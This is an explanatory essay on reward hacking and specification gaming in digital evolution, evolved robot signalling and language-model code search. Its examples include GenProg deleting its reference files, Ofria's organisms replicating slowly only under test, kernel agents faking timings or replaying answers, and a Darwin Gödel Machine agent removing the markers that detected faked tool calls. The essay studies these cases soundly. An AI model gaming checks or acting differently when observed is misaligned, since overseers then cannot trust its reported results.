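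The program tried 100 random changes to the network and kept those that improved its discrimination. It then tried 100 changes to the signal and kept those that made the signal easier to discriminate. It repeated this cycle 500 times, and the signals became bright and symmetrical. Enquist and Arak suggested that symmetry in nature may be a by-product of the need to recognise objects from different positions and angles.

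Bullock and Cliff also got symmetrical signals when they used the same four orientations. When they used sixteen, spaced 22.5 degrees apart, the signals moved towards a single bold colour. Signals that started with perfect left-right symmetry ended up much the same way. The network did best with a signal that looked alike in every view. A pattern that repeats every quarter turn is enough for four views, but a plain colour is better for sixteen. In a later version, *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, they point out that a fish would have to swim upside down, straight up and straight down to show its markings in the four orientations of the original model.

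Two other results came partly from how the program worked. When a mutation pushed a colour value past its limit, the program set it to the limit, which favoured bright colours. The program also calculated each network's average performance exactly, so even a tiny improvement counted. When Bullock and Cliff added random noise to each trial instead, the signals came out only slightly more symmetrical than random ones.

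The network and the signal shared one score in this model, so misleading the network would not have raised the signal's score. The result did mislead the researchers, who took it for a fact about vision when evolution had exploited a regularity in their test. Bullock and Cliff warn that any evolutionary simulation is open to this kind of exploitation.

### Other learned evaluators

The linear example works the same way whether evolution or training sets the weights. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* treats individual learning and evolution as two ways of acquiring the same kind of association between stimulus and response. In either case, a learned evaluator's errors lie mostly where it had no training data, because nothing has corrected them there.

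A low average error on random examples does little to protect a receiver against a signaller under selection. Suppose the female in the example can see ten features that no male has yet had, and each has a weight of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Her average error over randomly chosen new features is zero. But males who try the features one after another will find one that she overrates unless all ten weights are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases. If they keep every feature that raises her response, they will keep five on average.

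Animal receivers that choose badly leave fewer offspring, so selection gradually removes the biases that signallers exploit. Most artificial evaluators lack this advantage. An evaluator with fixed weights repeats the same mistake until someone notices and retrains it, which is also how language models come to exploit reward models. Retraining on the exploited cases corrects them but leaves other unfamiliar inputs untested. A second evaluator with a different training history may catch some of the signals that fool the first, since its hidden preferences are likely to differ. That protection weakens if the signaller is also selected to satisfy the second evaluator.

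## Programs and creatures evolved against a fitness function (from the 1990s)

Enquist and Arak's symmetrical signals came partly from how they set up their simulation. People who use evolution to design robots and software have had similar surprises, and for decades they mostly shared the stories by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from more than 50 researchers.

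### Loose measures

In 1994 Karl Sims described virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. Bodies and networks evolved together. Sims hoped for walking or snake-like movement, and his fitness function measured each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. His early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that travelled by falling over, and some added a somersault to go further.

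Suppose a pole 20 metres tall topples without its foot slipping. Its centre moves 10 metres sideways, so it averages 1 metre per second over a ten-second test. A taller pole scores higher, and mutations can make a body taller a little at a time, raising the score at each step. Walking brings no reward until a creature has both legs and a network that moves them in a useful order. Sims let each creature settle before he started measuring, so falling no longer raised its score.

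Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced some creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, so a motionless tower would score zero. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times better, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched them move. Each had a heavy head on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

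A strange solution can still be a good one. Another team evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk with each foot on the ground for a given share of the time, so that it could cope with broken legs. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Sims's creatures and this robot both met the stated requirement in a way nobody expected, but only the robot's designers wanted the result.

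### Gaps in the test and damage to the scoring

GenProg repairs programs by evolution, and its fitness function is the number of tests a candidate passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. A better test would also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input. In another project the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

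Evolution can also exploit the order of the test cases. Researchers who wanted networks to learn which foods were poisonous always alternated safe and poisonous items. High-scoring networks evolved with almost no connections. They ignored the food and reversed whatever had happened last time. Presenting the items in random order solved this.

In one GenProg experiment, a candidate program broke the scoring. The test function compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks if it found nothing to compare. The deletion gave this candidate little advantage because its rivals' scores became perfect too, but selection can't favour better programs once every candidate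 has the same score.

### Ofria's experiment

Unlike these programs, the digital organisms that Charles Ofria studied had to behave differently when someone was checking. Each organism was a short computer program that copied itself, sometimes with errors. Organisms that performed certain calculations on their input numbers got to run faster, and so replicated faster.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates, separately from how they evolve to replicate faster, so he tried to block improvements in replication speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level at first, as he expected, but later they began to rise.

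The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population, where the inputs were different.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that the organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now did the useful calculations only some of the time, at random, so one that did a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test.

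Half of such mutants die in the test, but the survivors and their descendants keep the benefit. If the calculation doubles the replication rate, an organism that does it half the time replicates 1.5 times as fast on average. If both have room to grow, its descendants double 15 times in the time it takes an ordinary organism's to double 10 times, which makes them 32 times as numerous.

The solution that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and remove, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could then no longer gain by replicating slowly only in a separate test.

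This is functional deception, with the test as the receiver. The system kept these organisms because they appeared slow, and would have deleted them if it had measured their normal speed. The organisms did not need to understand the test or plan to pass it. Suppose one in a thousand faster mutants happens to stop when it receives the test inputs. The test removes the other 999 and leaves that one without fast competitors, so the test itself selects for the fast mutants it fails to detect.

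The collection can't show how often any of this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as what they called "greatest hits", and nobody counted the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended. Published papers are a poor guide too, because researchers usually fix these faults and report only the final runs. Lehman and colleagues think selecting for the wrong thing is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, and they suggest a survey to find out how often surprises occur.

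### Deceptive landscapes and novelty search

Like the search with ten switches, evolution can also get stuck when nothing is wrong with the measure of success. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied this with simulated robots in mazes. Each robot has six sensors that measure the distance to walls and four that show the direction of the goal, and a neural network turns these readings into movement. An obvious fitness function is how close the robot finishes to the goal.

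Suppose a robot is scored on how close it ends to a goal 10 metres north of the start, behind a wall. One corridor runs north and ends 2 metres short of the goal. The only route to the goal first leads south, to a point 14 metres from it, before turning back. A robot that learns only the first part of this route scores worse than one that never moves, so selection removes it and the population collects in the dead end. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes Lehman and Stanley's description of such an objective as "actively pointing the wrong way".

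Stanley got the idea for a solution from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing which ones will reproduce. He was breeding from a picture that looked like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now resembled wheels. He soon had a picture of a car. If he had been trying to make a car and had kept only the most car-like pictures, he would probably have thrown the alien away.

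Novelty search, which he developed with Lehman, ignores the distance to the goal and rewards robots for doing something new. In a maze, this usually means finishing somewhere new. The usual formula for the novelty of a robot x is

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ d(x, xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₖ are the k robots that finished nearest to it, among the current population and an archive of earlier robots, and d is the distance between finishing points. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), a later comparison on similar mazes, used the 15 nearest. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, another one there scores almost nothing. The robot that turns south scores well, and one of its descendants may make the next turn. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search solved a hard maze in nearly every run, while selection by distance nearly always failed.

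Novelty search works well in a closed maze because robots can finish in only a limited range of places. If the outer wall had a gap, robots could keep scoring as new by wandering further away. The designer also has to choose which differences count as new, and finishing position is a good choice here mainly because the goal is a position. Novelty search doesn't protect against a loose measure either, since someone still has to recognise a good solution when it appears. If Sims had used it and then picked the fastest creature, he might still have got one that fell over.

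Ordinary selection sometimes crosses a deceptive fitness landscape without help. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved digital organisms that could perform logical functions, the hardest of which was checking whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. This function evolved in about half of their populations. Several of the successful lineages acquired harmful mutations along the way, and in two cases a mutation halved fitness before a later one completed the function.

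### Language models as a source of mutations

Most random changes to a program break it or do nothing useful, so researchers now often have language models write the variants. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some of the better-scoring programs and prompts it to write new ones. An evaluator, usually written by the user, then runs and scores each new program. The evaluator is the fitness function, and the programs exploit it much as GenProg's programs exploited theirs.

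*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports one AlphaEvolve user's account that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. The AlphaEvolve team gave another model a list of known hacks and had it criticise each evaluator before the search began. This caught many common problems, but new hacks still often appeared during the runs.

A hack that raises only one program's score can ruin the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the system will keep choosing the hacked program as a parent, so its descendants take over the population. The paper's system, Vesper, has a separate agent read the code of every candidate that passes evaluation, and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents. That should help, but any hacks the agent misses will have less competition, as in Ofria's experiment.

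It is less clear how much the evolutionary part contributes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that asking a model for many independent attempts often works as well as evolutionary search and generates far less text. If so, many of the hacks may come from the model's knowledge of code rather than from generations of selection.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

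In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. The company claimed that some were 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system was avoiding the correctness check in several cases. Sakana confirmed that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

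In the company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with loopholes, so the real improvements were much smaller than the benchmark suggested. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. KernelBench tested each kernel on only one input configuration, and on some tasks the output hardly varied, so a kernel could leave out work and still pass.

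Lange and colleagues built a harder benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions. They also had language models check kernels for three types of error before running them. The checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time, on sets of only 30 kernels each. Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels still needs screening. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) had to check each of the archive's fastest correct kernels for gaming before it could compare its own kernels with them.

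Unlike the older anecdotes, some recent studies of kernel-writing agents give rates. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. In the most common exploit, 6.4% of submissions calculated with less precise numbers than the task required and converted the result back. Another 3.3% replaced the timing functions to report shorter times, and 1.6% saved the correct answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the speed test. This last group, like Ofria's organisms, behaved differently in different parts of the evaluation.

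*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports much higher figures. It gave agents one set of tests and hid another. In 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a benchmark of algorithm problems, the public score improved but the hidden one did not. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100, so the gap between proxy and goal widened as optimisation continued. These figures probably overstate how common deliberate-looking exploits were, since code that merely fits the public tests too closely would also count. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made things worse.

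### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied evolutionary search to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The language model inside each agent stays fixed, while the agent changes the tools and instructions around it. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. Better agents are more likely to become parents, but weaker ones always have some chance. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Its lineage included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only the best agent might have discarded them.

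The agents sometimes wrote fake records of software tests they had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls this reward hacking. Its appendix describes it as hallucination and says it tended to happen when the model had a very long text to work with. Hallucination seems the better description. The fake record did not change the benchmark score, and it misled the agent, which later treated its changes as tested. There is no evidence that selection favoured it.

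A clearer case came when the researchers tried to evolve agents that didn't fake tool calls. Their code added special markers whenever an agent used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text showed that it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 by avoiding such imitations and using tools whenever it called the model. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by improving how it detected and handled fake calls. Another scored 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It hadn't solved the problem, but had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector could no longer find fake calls.

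The researchers caught this because the archive recorded every change. They had hidden the checking code from the agents, and report that hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code makes it harder for a language model to work out a hack by reading, but gives less protection against trial and error. Ofria's organisms evolved a way past his test without being able to read it.

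### Do evolution strategies hack less?

Qiu and colleagues' claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning rests on a single task. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to give short answers, using the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|.

The reward checks only length, so a meaningless string of the right length gets full marks. The researchers compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Models trained with evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty.

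The main results include two settings for evolution strategies, with four runs each. None of these eight runs produced a hack, which is encouraging, but if the true rate were one run in five, there would still be a 17% chance of seeing none in eight. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct evidence for their hypothesis about why the two methods behave differently.

Evolution strategies can exploit some faults. A team at the University of Freiburg used them to train a network to play the Atari game Q*bert, and the network found a bug that made the platforms blink and the points keep rising after the first level. The bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

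Two later studies compared the methods again, though neither tested reward hacking. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO scored higher than evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons on smaller models, usually by a few percentage points. Evolution strategies also made one model gradually worse at an older task, and the decline continued after the model had stopped improving at the new one.

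Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that evolution strategies matched or beat GRPO on four tasks. But when they trained a model on the tasks one after another, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. They attribute the drop to random drift. Most changes to the weights barely affect the reward, so selection doesn't correct them and they accumulate.

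These results weaken one part of the original case. Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies could shorten a model's answers while changing its behaviour less than GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues saw a similar pattern after the first task, but over the whole series evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour more on tasks it wasn't training on. A harder test of the reward-hacking claim would use a trick that survives small changes to the weights, such as answering every question with the same short word.

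## Robots that evolved misleading signals (2007 to 2012)

Ofria's organisms evolved ways to get past a test that stayed the same until he changed it. In nature, the receiver of a signal usually evolves too. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues in Lausanne studied this with robots that both sent and received signals. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), they evolved colonies that searched for food and could emit blue light. In three of the four treatments, the lights helped the robots find food. In the fourth, colonies with lights did worse than colonies without them.

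### The experiment

Colonies of ten robots started at random positions in a square arena three metres wide, with a food source towards one corner and a poison source towards the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could see them from anywhere in the arena. It could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper beneath them, which was grey under the food and black under the poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each colony went through ten one-minute trials. The trials ran in a physics simulator, but the evolved networks later produced the same behaviour in real robots.

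Each robot had a ring that could emit blue light, which the others could see. There was no direct penalty for using the light. But only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other off the food, so a robot that attracted others while feeding risked losing its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Two of the network's ten inputs registered contact with food and poison. They jumped to 1 on contact and faded by 5% every 50 milliseconds, which gave the robot a brief memory of the contact. The other eight measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. All ten connected directly to three outputs, one for each of the robot's two tracks and one for its light. Evolution therefore had 30 weights to adjust, each between −1 and 1. The robot's light came on whenever its weighted inputs added up to more than zero.

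In a network like this, one weight can be enough to hide food. Suppose the robot's view of its surroundings contributes 0.4 to the light output, and the weight on the food input is −0.9. Away from food, the total is 0.4, so the light is on. When the robot reaches the food, the total drops to −0.5 and the light goes off. It comes back on about 0.8 seconds after the robot leaves, once the memory has faded.

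Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations from random weights. The researchers varied whether colonies consisted of ten clones or ten unrelated robots. They also varied whether the parents of the next generation were the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all the robots from the 20 best colonies. They ran each of the four resulting treatments 20 times with working lights and 20 times with the lights disabled.

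### Useful and misleading lights

Mitri (2009) reports in her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, that working lights raised average performance by 7.1% to 16.7% in the two treatments with clones and the one that selected whole colonies of unrelated robots.

Clones selected by colony evolved two opposite codes. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. The food signal worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197, but no population changed from one code to the other in the last 200 generations. A mutation that moved the signal from poison to food would have made robots avoid the food until a second mutation changed their response.

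The lights lowered performance only when colonies consisted of unrelated robots and selection acted on individuals. Performance in this treatment was 4.7% lower than with the lights disabled, and robots in all 20 populations tended to light up away from food. To measure how robots responded to the light, Floreano and colleagues placed them 50 cm from a stationary, lit robot and checked whether they had moved closer after ten time steps. In 17 of the 20 populations, they tended to approach, even though the light no longer seemed to indicate food.

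The researchers called this deceptive signalling and proposed an explanation. Robots in the first generations lit up more or less at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, which concentrated blue light there and made it useful to approach. Robots then evolved to light up elsewhere, which reduced competition at the food.

### From random light to dimming near food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this explanation with two further experiments on unrelated robots selected individually. The network was almost the same, but had 33 weights instead of 30.

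In the first experiment, each robot's light was on at random half the time, wherever the robot was. From the third generation on, blue light was still significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere in the arena, only because more robots were there. Within about ten generations, robots evolved to approach the blue light, which was only a cue to the food's location.

To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a searching robot's view from brightest to dimmest in blue. They then counted how often the food lay in each rank. If p₁ to p₄ are these shares, the information is

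I = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The index I is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any rank and 1 when it is always in the brightest quarter. It would also be 1 if the food were always in the dimmest quarter, so it measures how predictable the food's direction is from the light, whether the food is in the brighter or the dimmer direction.

In the second experiment the lights could evolve. Information rose at first, as before, and peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It would be 0.12 if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%. Robots then crowded around the food, and those that stayed dark while feeding were more likely to keep their places. Robots began to light up less, especially near food, and information fell sharply until generation 46. After generation 52 they were much less likely to light up near food than near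 poison.

Yet the blue light never stopped carrying some information about food, and robots were still slightly attracted to it on average when the experiment ended at generation 500. Their behaviour varied widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

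### The feedback loop

Mitri and colleagues explain the remaining light by feedback between signallers and receivers. When light near food is informative, robots that approach it find food sooner, so attraction to light spreads. A feeding robot with its light on then draws competitors and may lose its place, so selection favours robots that go dark. As more of them go dark, light becomes a less reliable sign of food. Robots then gain less by approaching it, so attraction weakens. A feeding robot that still lights up now draws fewer competitors, so there is little selection against it.

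Mutation keeps making some dark robots light up near food again. For illustration, assume this happens to 1% of dark robots each generation, with no mutations in the other direction. If robots that light up near food leave 10% fewer descendants than dark ones, their share settles at 10% (1% divided by 10%). If the disadvantage shrank to 2%, their share would settle at half. But before it gets that high, the light becomes informative again, robots' attraction to it recovers, and selection against lighting up strengthens. The population therefore settles in a state where the light carries little information and many kinds of signaller and receiver coexist.

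The timing fits this account. The robots' attraction to light rose until generation 36 and then fell until generation 200, whereas it kept rising in the experiment with random lights. The evidence that attraction drives selection against light near food is weaker, because the average correlation between the two was only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

To test the role of mutation, the researchers cut the mutation rate, and the rate at which parents' weights were recombined, a hundredfold from generation 250. Robots then lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, so mutation had accounted for some of the light. Information and attraction stayed about the same, because robots with fewer harmful mutations were better at finding food, and having more of them gathered there made up for each one lighting up less often.

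### Why robots kept approaching the light

That last result helps explain why receivers kept responding. Most lights can be away from the food while the brightest direction still tends to point towards it. Suppose one robot is searching while five feed and four wander. If each feeding robot is lit 12% of the time and each wandering robot 50% of the time, an average of 0.6 feeding robots and 2 wandering ones are lit. A light chosen at random is then more than three times as likely to be away from the food as near it.

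But the wandering robots are scattered around the arena, so each quarter of the searcher's view contains about 0.5 of their lights on average. The feeding robots are all in one place, so the quarter with the food contains about 1.1 lights, compared with 0.5 in each of the others. A robot that steers towards more blue light will sometimes end up beside a robot that has found nothing, but it will still find food sooner than one that picks a direction at random. Fleeing from alarm calls is similarly useful to capuchins, because some of the calls are true.

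Signallers can hide the food more easily than they can keep using the light to send other robots the wrong way. If the brightest quarter usually pointed away from food, robots that avoided blue light would find food sooner, and selection would favour them.

Poor responses can also persist because selection against them is weak. Mitri compared the performance of robots with different levels of attraction to blue light in the last ten generations. Robots with a slight attraction had the highest average performance, 0.29. But 97.7% of robots had responses in a range, from moderate attraction to mild repulsion, where performance did not differ significantly from that maximum.

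The remaining 2.3% had extreme responses and averaged 0.01. Mitri attributes the colonies' 4.7% loss to these robots, but they seem too few to explain all of it. If 2.3% of robots score 0.01 instead of 0.29, the average falls by about 2%. The rest of the loss may come from the other robots, whose losses were too small to detect.

Some of the harm may also be a side effect of having working lights. Mutations in the weights that connect blue light to the tracks can make a robot chase every light or flee from all of them, but they do no damage when the lights are disabled, because those weights then never affect movement.

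### Concealment or lying

Floreano and colleagues described lighting up away from food as a deceptive strategy. Two years later, Mitri concluded in her thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information. Going dark at the food conceals where it is, but lighting up elsewhere can lead searching robots to the wrong place.

The 2009 results support concealment. Robots in the first generations were lit about half the time, wherever they were. If selection dims them mainly near food, the remaining light will be mostly away from food, even if no robot ever gained by lighting up there. So the pattern that looked like lying in 2007 could be what was left after robots evolved to conceal food by going dark near it. Going dark is also not a false signal, because in this network a quarter of the view with no blue light contributes nothing to the steering, so a dark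 robot can't send others in the wrong direction.

The incentives also favour hiding over false signalling. A robot that turns off its light while feeding is immediately less likely to lose its place. A robot that lights up away from food gains only if it draws competitors away and then finds the food itself. Mitri and colleagues measured selection against lighting up near food. To show that robots also evolved false signals, they would need evidence that lighting up away from food raised a robot's own score.

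The 2007 findings about receivers hold whatever selection favoured in the signallers. Colonies did worse with working lights, and robots approached a lit robot that was nowhere near food. It is still uncertain whether the lights away from food were functional deception, since selection may not have favoured them for misleading others.

Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, accept the stronger description and take the 2007 experiment as a sign that functionally deceptive behaviour can evolve in very simple systems. They conclude that researchers comparing the minds of different species should look at how complex a deception is, or how many situations it works in, because little can be learned about a mind from deception alone. Their conclusion holds even if the robots were only hiding food from competitors, since that might also look clever in an animal.

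### Relatedness and reliability

Clones and unrelated robots are the two extremes of relatedness. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested five levels in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, with 30 populations at each level and selection always on individuals. Groups now had eight robots, and six could feed at once. The researchers created intermediate levels by mixing clones of different robots. For example, a group with three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third has a relatedness of 0.25, because that is the probability that two robots chosen at random from the group are clones of each other.

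They measured reliability in the same way as information, but left out moments when a robot saw no blue light. This is useful because a population that stops emitting light reveals little, but that alone doesn't make it score as unreliable. Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and groups with more reliable signals also found more food (a correlation of 0.84). Most of the gain in performance came at low and middling levels of relatedness, and groups with a relatedness of 0.75 did about as well as clones.

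The researchers also evolved robots that could light up but could not see blue light. Relatedness made no significant difference to how well these robots fed, so it must have helped the robots that could see blue light mainly through their signals. Among unrelated robots, those that could see blue light did significantly worse than those that could not. This is the most direct evidence that the lights harmed receivers, because both groups had lights in their arena but only one could respond to them.

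How often robots lit up was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were. Groups of clones that lit up more found more food, while groups of unrelated robots that lit up more found less. Biologists often measure honesty by counting signals because they can't see what a receiver sees, so they may be using a misleading proxy in some species. When the researchers deducted 0.04 points for every 50 milliseconds of light, reliability still depended on relatedness in much the same way. The deduction applied wherever a robot lit up, so it did not single out misleading lights.

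Relatedness had a similar effect in a selection experiment with bacteria that coordinate by releasing signal molecules. Populations that evolved with lower relatedness showed less activity in a gene involved in making the signal (*Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, 2015).

### Chance and history

Shared interests made useful signals likely in these experiments but did not determine which signals evolved. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) evolved 20 populations of robots for 1,000 generations under identical conditions. Each group consisted of 20 cloned robots that could shine green or blue. There was one food source and no poison, and robots could detect the food only when they were on it.

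All 20 populations evolved to shine one colour near the food. In 11 of them, robots used almost no other signal. In the other nine, they also shone the second colour while away from food, as a sign that there was none. The two groups began to diverge within ten generations, depending on which habit happened to spread first. When the researchers prevented robots from shining the second colour away from food, performance fell in the nine populations that used this signal but not in the other 11.

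The simpler, one-signal system worked better, with robots on the food 19.6% of the time, against 16.8% for the two-signal system. The researchers then put ten robots from one population in an arena with ten from another, which none of them had encountered during evolution. The share of time on food fell by 44%, to 11.1%, in the one-signal populations and by 16%, to 14%, in the two-signal populations. So the population that scored higher during evolution often did worse when mixed with another population.

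Biologists think evolutionary history plays a similar role in animals. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation in animal communication* (2026) explains that distantly related species are less likely to evolve the same solution to the same problem, because selection has to build on the traits each species inherited.

### Who shares the payoff

The four treatments of 2007 used the same arena, lights and networks, but differed in who benefited when one robot helped another find food. A robot that helped a clone helped copies of its own weights to reproduce. Under colony selection, a robot that helped any member of its colony raised the score that decided whether its own weights survived. Only unrelated robots selected individually gained nothing by helping.

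A rule from evolutionary biology makes the role of relatedness exact. Hamilton's rule holds that a helpful behaviour spreads when

rb − c > 0,

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the other party gains and r is their relatedness. Suppose a feeding robot that lights up loses 10 points on average through crowding, while the robot it attracts gains 50. Among clones the result is 50 − 10 = 40, so lighting up spreads. At a relatedness of 0.25 it is 12.5 − 10 = 2.5, which is barely enough. Among unrelated robots it is −10. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that helping in simulated robots did depend on relatedness, costs and benefits.

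The same pattern appears without any signals. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots that pushed tokens to a wall. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned one point for every robot in the group. Unrelated robots always specialised in small tokens, while clones mostly pushed large ones.

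This suggests rewarding each robot in a group for what the group achieves. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) argues more generally that a swarm does better on its designer's objective when each robot's interests match the group's. But in the 2007 controls with the lights disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony did worse than robots in any other treatment. Shared rewards removed the reason to hide food, but they also made selection less accurate. A colony's score is weak evidence of how well any one robot performed, so weak robots in a good colony reproduce along with the strong ones.

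The robots' neural networks were small. They had no layer between inputs and outputs, their only memory was a fading trace of food or poison, and they didn't change during a robot's life. A robot couldn't recognise another one or remember which lights had misled it, so receivers couldn't punish a signaller or stop trusting it. A robot also couldn't work out what another knew and choose its signal accordingly. The experiments therefore can't show whether a system with those abilities would hide more information or lie outright, or whether its receivers would catch it.

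## When maximising a proxy lowers the goal (from 2016)

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game by spinning in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists this example alongside an evolved circuit that picked up the oscillations of nearby computers by radio instead of producing its own. Maximising a proxy often works well, though, and since 2016 researchers have used mathematics and controlled experiments to work out when it helps, when it stops helping and when it does harm.

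In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which a proxy can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate some of them with the length of an answer, and length works as an example for all four:

- **Regressional:** length is only a rough guide to quality, so the longest answers are usually less good than their length suggests.
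- **Extremal:** longer answers are better up to a page or so, but not at fifty pages.
- **Causal:** well-informed writers write more, but padding an answer doesn't make its writer better informed.
- **Adversarial:** a writer who knows that length wins pads the answer on purpose.

### Goal plus error

The simplest model of a proxy is

proxy = goal + error.

Suppose a developer scores answers this way. The goal is quality, G, and the error, X, is independent of it. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that answers with a proxy score of p then have an average quality of

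p · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is real. An answer that scores 3 points above average is 1.5 points better on average, and the other 1.5 points are luck. If the error has three times the variance of the goal, only a quarter of the gain is real.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set still raises average quality, although the gap between score and quality grows. With both variances at 1, the highest-scoring of ten answers has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3.

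*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest kind of failure to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the right discount. In this example, that means halving every score, which makes the developer's expectations more realistic but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. Discounting changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others.

### Heavy-tailed errors

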